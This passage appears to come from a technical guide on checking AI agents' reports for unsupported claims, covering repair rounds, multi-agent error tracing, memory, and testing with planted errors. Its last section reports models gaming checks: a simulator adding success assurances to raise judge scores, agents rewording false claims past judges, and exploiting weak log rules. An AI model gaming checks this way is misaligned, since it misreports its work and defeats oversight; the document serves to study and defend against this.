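Additional rounds of correction bring smaller and smaller gains. When *KG-Guard* (2026) used a detector to guide corrections to answers drawn from a database, the largest gain came after the first round, and many answers were still flagged when they reached the round limit. Nguyen and Bagci allow two rounds per failed check, and GSAR also defaults to two replanning attempts.

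A sensible rule is to repair a claim once and try again only if the agent has new evidence. If the claim still fails, the agent should delete it or say what it could not support. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) limits the damage from each round with instructions to change only the flagged claims, add no new facts, and otherwise edit only for coherence. The agent should then recheck every changed sentence, preferably with a different check from the one that prompted the rewrite. For instance, if urlhealth labels a replacement link as live, the agent still needs to check that the linked page supports the claim.

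### Claims that pass between agents and into memory

When several agents work on a report, one may use another's mistake as evidence. Hirsch and colleagues located such mistakes by comparing each agent's output with its input. They separated invented content from three citation faults: relying on uncited input, dropping all the citations, and citing only some of the necessary sources. For each bad sentence in the final report, they started with the agent that wrote it and worked backwards until they found a mistake.

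In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. Yet the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agent that wrote its notes. Part of the explanation is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The tracing method may also exaggerate the orchestrator's share. It stops at the first mistake, so if the researcher invents a sentence and the orchestrator then miscites it, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

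Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62% of summaries of several pages. It is therefore safer to pass on extracts with their page addresses than a combined summary.

The final writer needs a check even when the earlier work is sound. In *KAPPA*, the coordinating agent's reports contained errors in every run, including 25 in one case. The major errors were statements that the records didn't support, such as a suggested correction that no reviewer had proposed. A separate fact-checking agent found these errors before delivery.

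Nguyen and Bagci check every hand-off between agents. Each agent writes a file in a fixed form, and if the file fails a check, it goes back to that agent with the reason. Yang and colleagues recommend that each hand-off record list established results with their evidence, and list pending checks separately. The next agent then can't mistake "the timeout still needs a test" for "the timeout is safe".

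Memory carries the same risk from one session to the next. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* advises developers to check a claim before storing it and to keep the result with the entry. If the agent later finds an invented claim, the software should mark everything the agent stored in the session for rechecking and alert any agents that may have used it. Marking an entry as invalid is better than deleting it, because the history shows where the error spread. The guidance reports no test of how well these steps work.

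### Testing with planted errors and clean controls

Error rates for separate checks don't show how the whole arrangement performs, especially once repair can add mistakes. A developer can test it in five steps:

1. Collect new reports from the agent, and have people confirm a set of supported claims.
2. Change some of these claims so that the evidence no longer supports them, and leave the others alone as controls.
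3. Run every check and repair as in normal use.
4. Count the planted errors caught and the controls flagged.
5. Read the final reports to see which planted errors are gone and which controls survived intact.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as a wrong file count, a test result from an older version, a citation moved to a related page, or an invented earlier finding. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of error-finding in scientific papers, requires each planted error to be coherent throughout the text, not obvious, and identifiable from the text alone. In an agent's report, the checker should be able to identify each error from the cited pages or the log. These errors test the checks, unlike the defects planted in OverclaimBench's files, which test the agent's review.

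To test their checkers, Nguyen and Bagci pointed five citations at the wrong papers and widened six claims beyond their evidence. The checkers found all of these errors in three repetitions and raised two false alarms. However, repeating the test on the same errors tells us little about how well the checkers would find others. With only six different widened claims and no misses, the true miss rate for such claims could still be as high as 39%.

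Natural errors were harder to catch. Two people read five finished papers and found five claims that went beyond the study, and the same claim checker caught three of them. One paper referred to "linear classifiers" when the study had tested only one type. The checker accepted the phrase because it compared the sentence with a list of approved claims, which included a true claim about that one type. After the researchers added a list of what the study had not tested, the checker caught four of the five. They made this change after seeing the errors, so the improvement needs to be tested on other papers. A developer should therefore also have people label a random sample of unaltered claims, including claims that passed the checks.

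The sample has to come from the agent's current output. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a study whose original plan was to accept any citation that an automatic verifier marked as real. A blind manual check of 20 such citations from a later set of texts found that 8 were fabricated. The true share could be from 22% to 61%, but even 22% was too high to ignore.

Claims from the same report often fail together, so the number of reports matters as well as the number of claims. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, the checker rejected all 12 fabricated claims used as controls. But a difference in how many planted defects the reviewers found was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for this kind of clustering.

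Other people can repeat these tests only if they have the agent's records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### When a check becomes a training target

If a developer rewards a model for passing the checks, the model can learn to pass them without becoming more accurate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a case in a model that simulates software environments by predicting what a tool would return. A language model scored the predictions during training. The simulator learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

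In response, the developers based part of the reward on code that tests for exact correctness. They had the judge grade content with only one right value by exact match, so that praise there did not raise the reward. They also hid the simulator's reasoning from the judge. A claim such as "all tests pass" could influence a lenient judge of agents' reports in the same way, although this model was not writing reports about its own work.

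Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. Rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims also favours reports that contain very little. Yang and colleagues propose scoring three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one so hedged that it hides real progress. All three should get the same task score, but the faithful one should get the highest reporting score.

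Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 unsupported claims, and a judge catches 80 of them. After the agent is trained against that judge, the judge flags none. The agent may have stopped making those 80 claims, leaving the 20 that the judge missed, or it may have learned to word them so that the judge accepts them, leaving all 100. The judge's flag rate is zero in both cases, so only a check that played no part in training can tell them apart.

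Hand-labelled samples and a judge from another model family are good candidates to keep out of training. Log comparisons are harder to game because the model doesn't write the log, but an agent can still exploit a weak rule. If reading one line counts as reading a file, the agent can learn to open every file and read one line of each.

Repair creates a similar pressure without any training, because an agent that rewrites a claim until a judge accepts it is also searching for wording the judge will pass. In the comparison by Mulakkayala and colleagues, a Qwen model had to approve each repair, and both deletion and rewriting appeared to help more when a Qwen judge scored the answers than when Llama or Gemma did. The judges also differed in strictness, so this is only weak evidence of the effect. To keep a held-out check useful, the developer should not send its verdicts to the agent or keep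 adjusting the agent's instructions until the agent passes.
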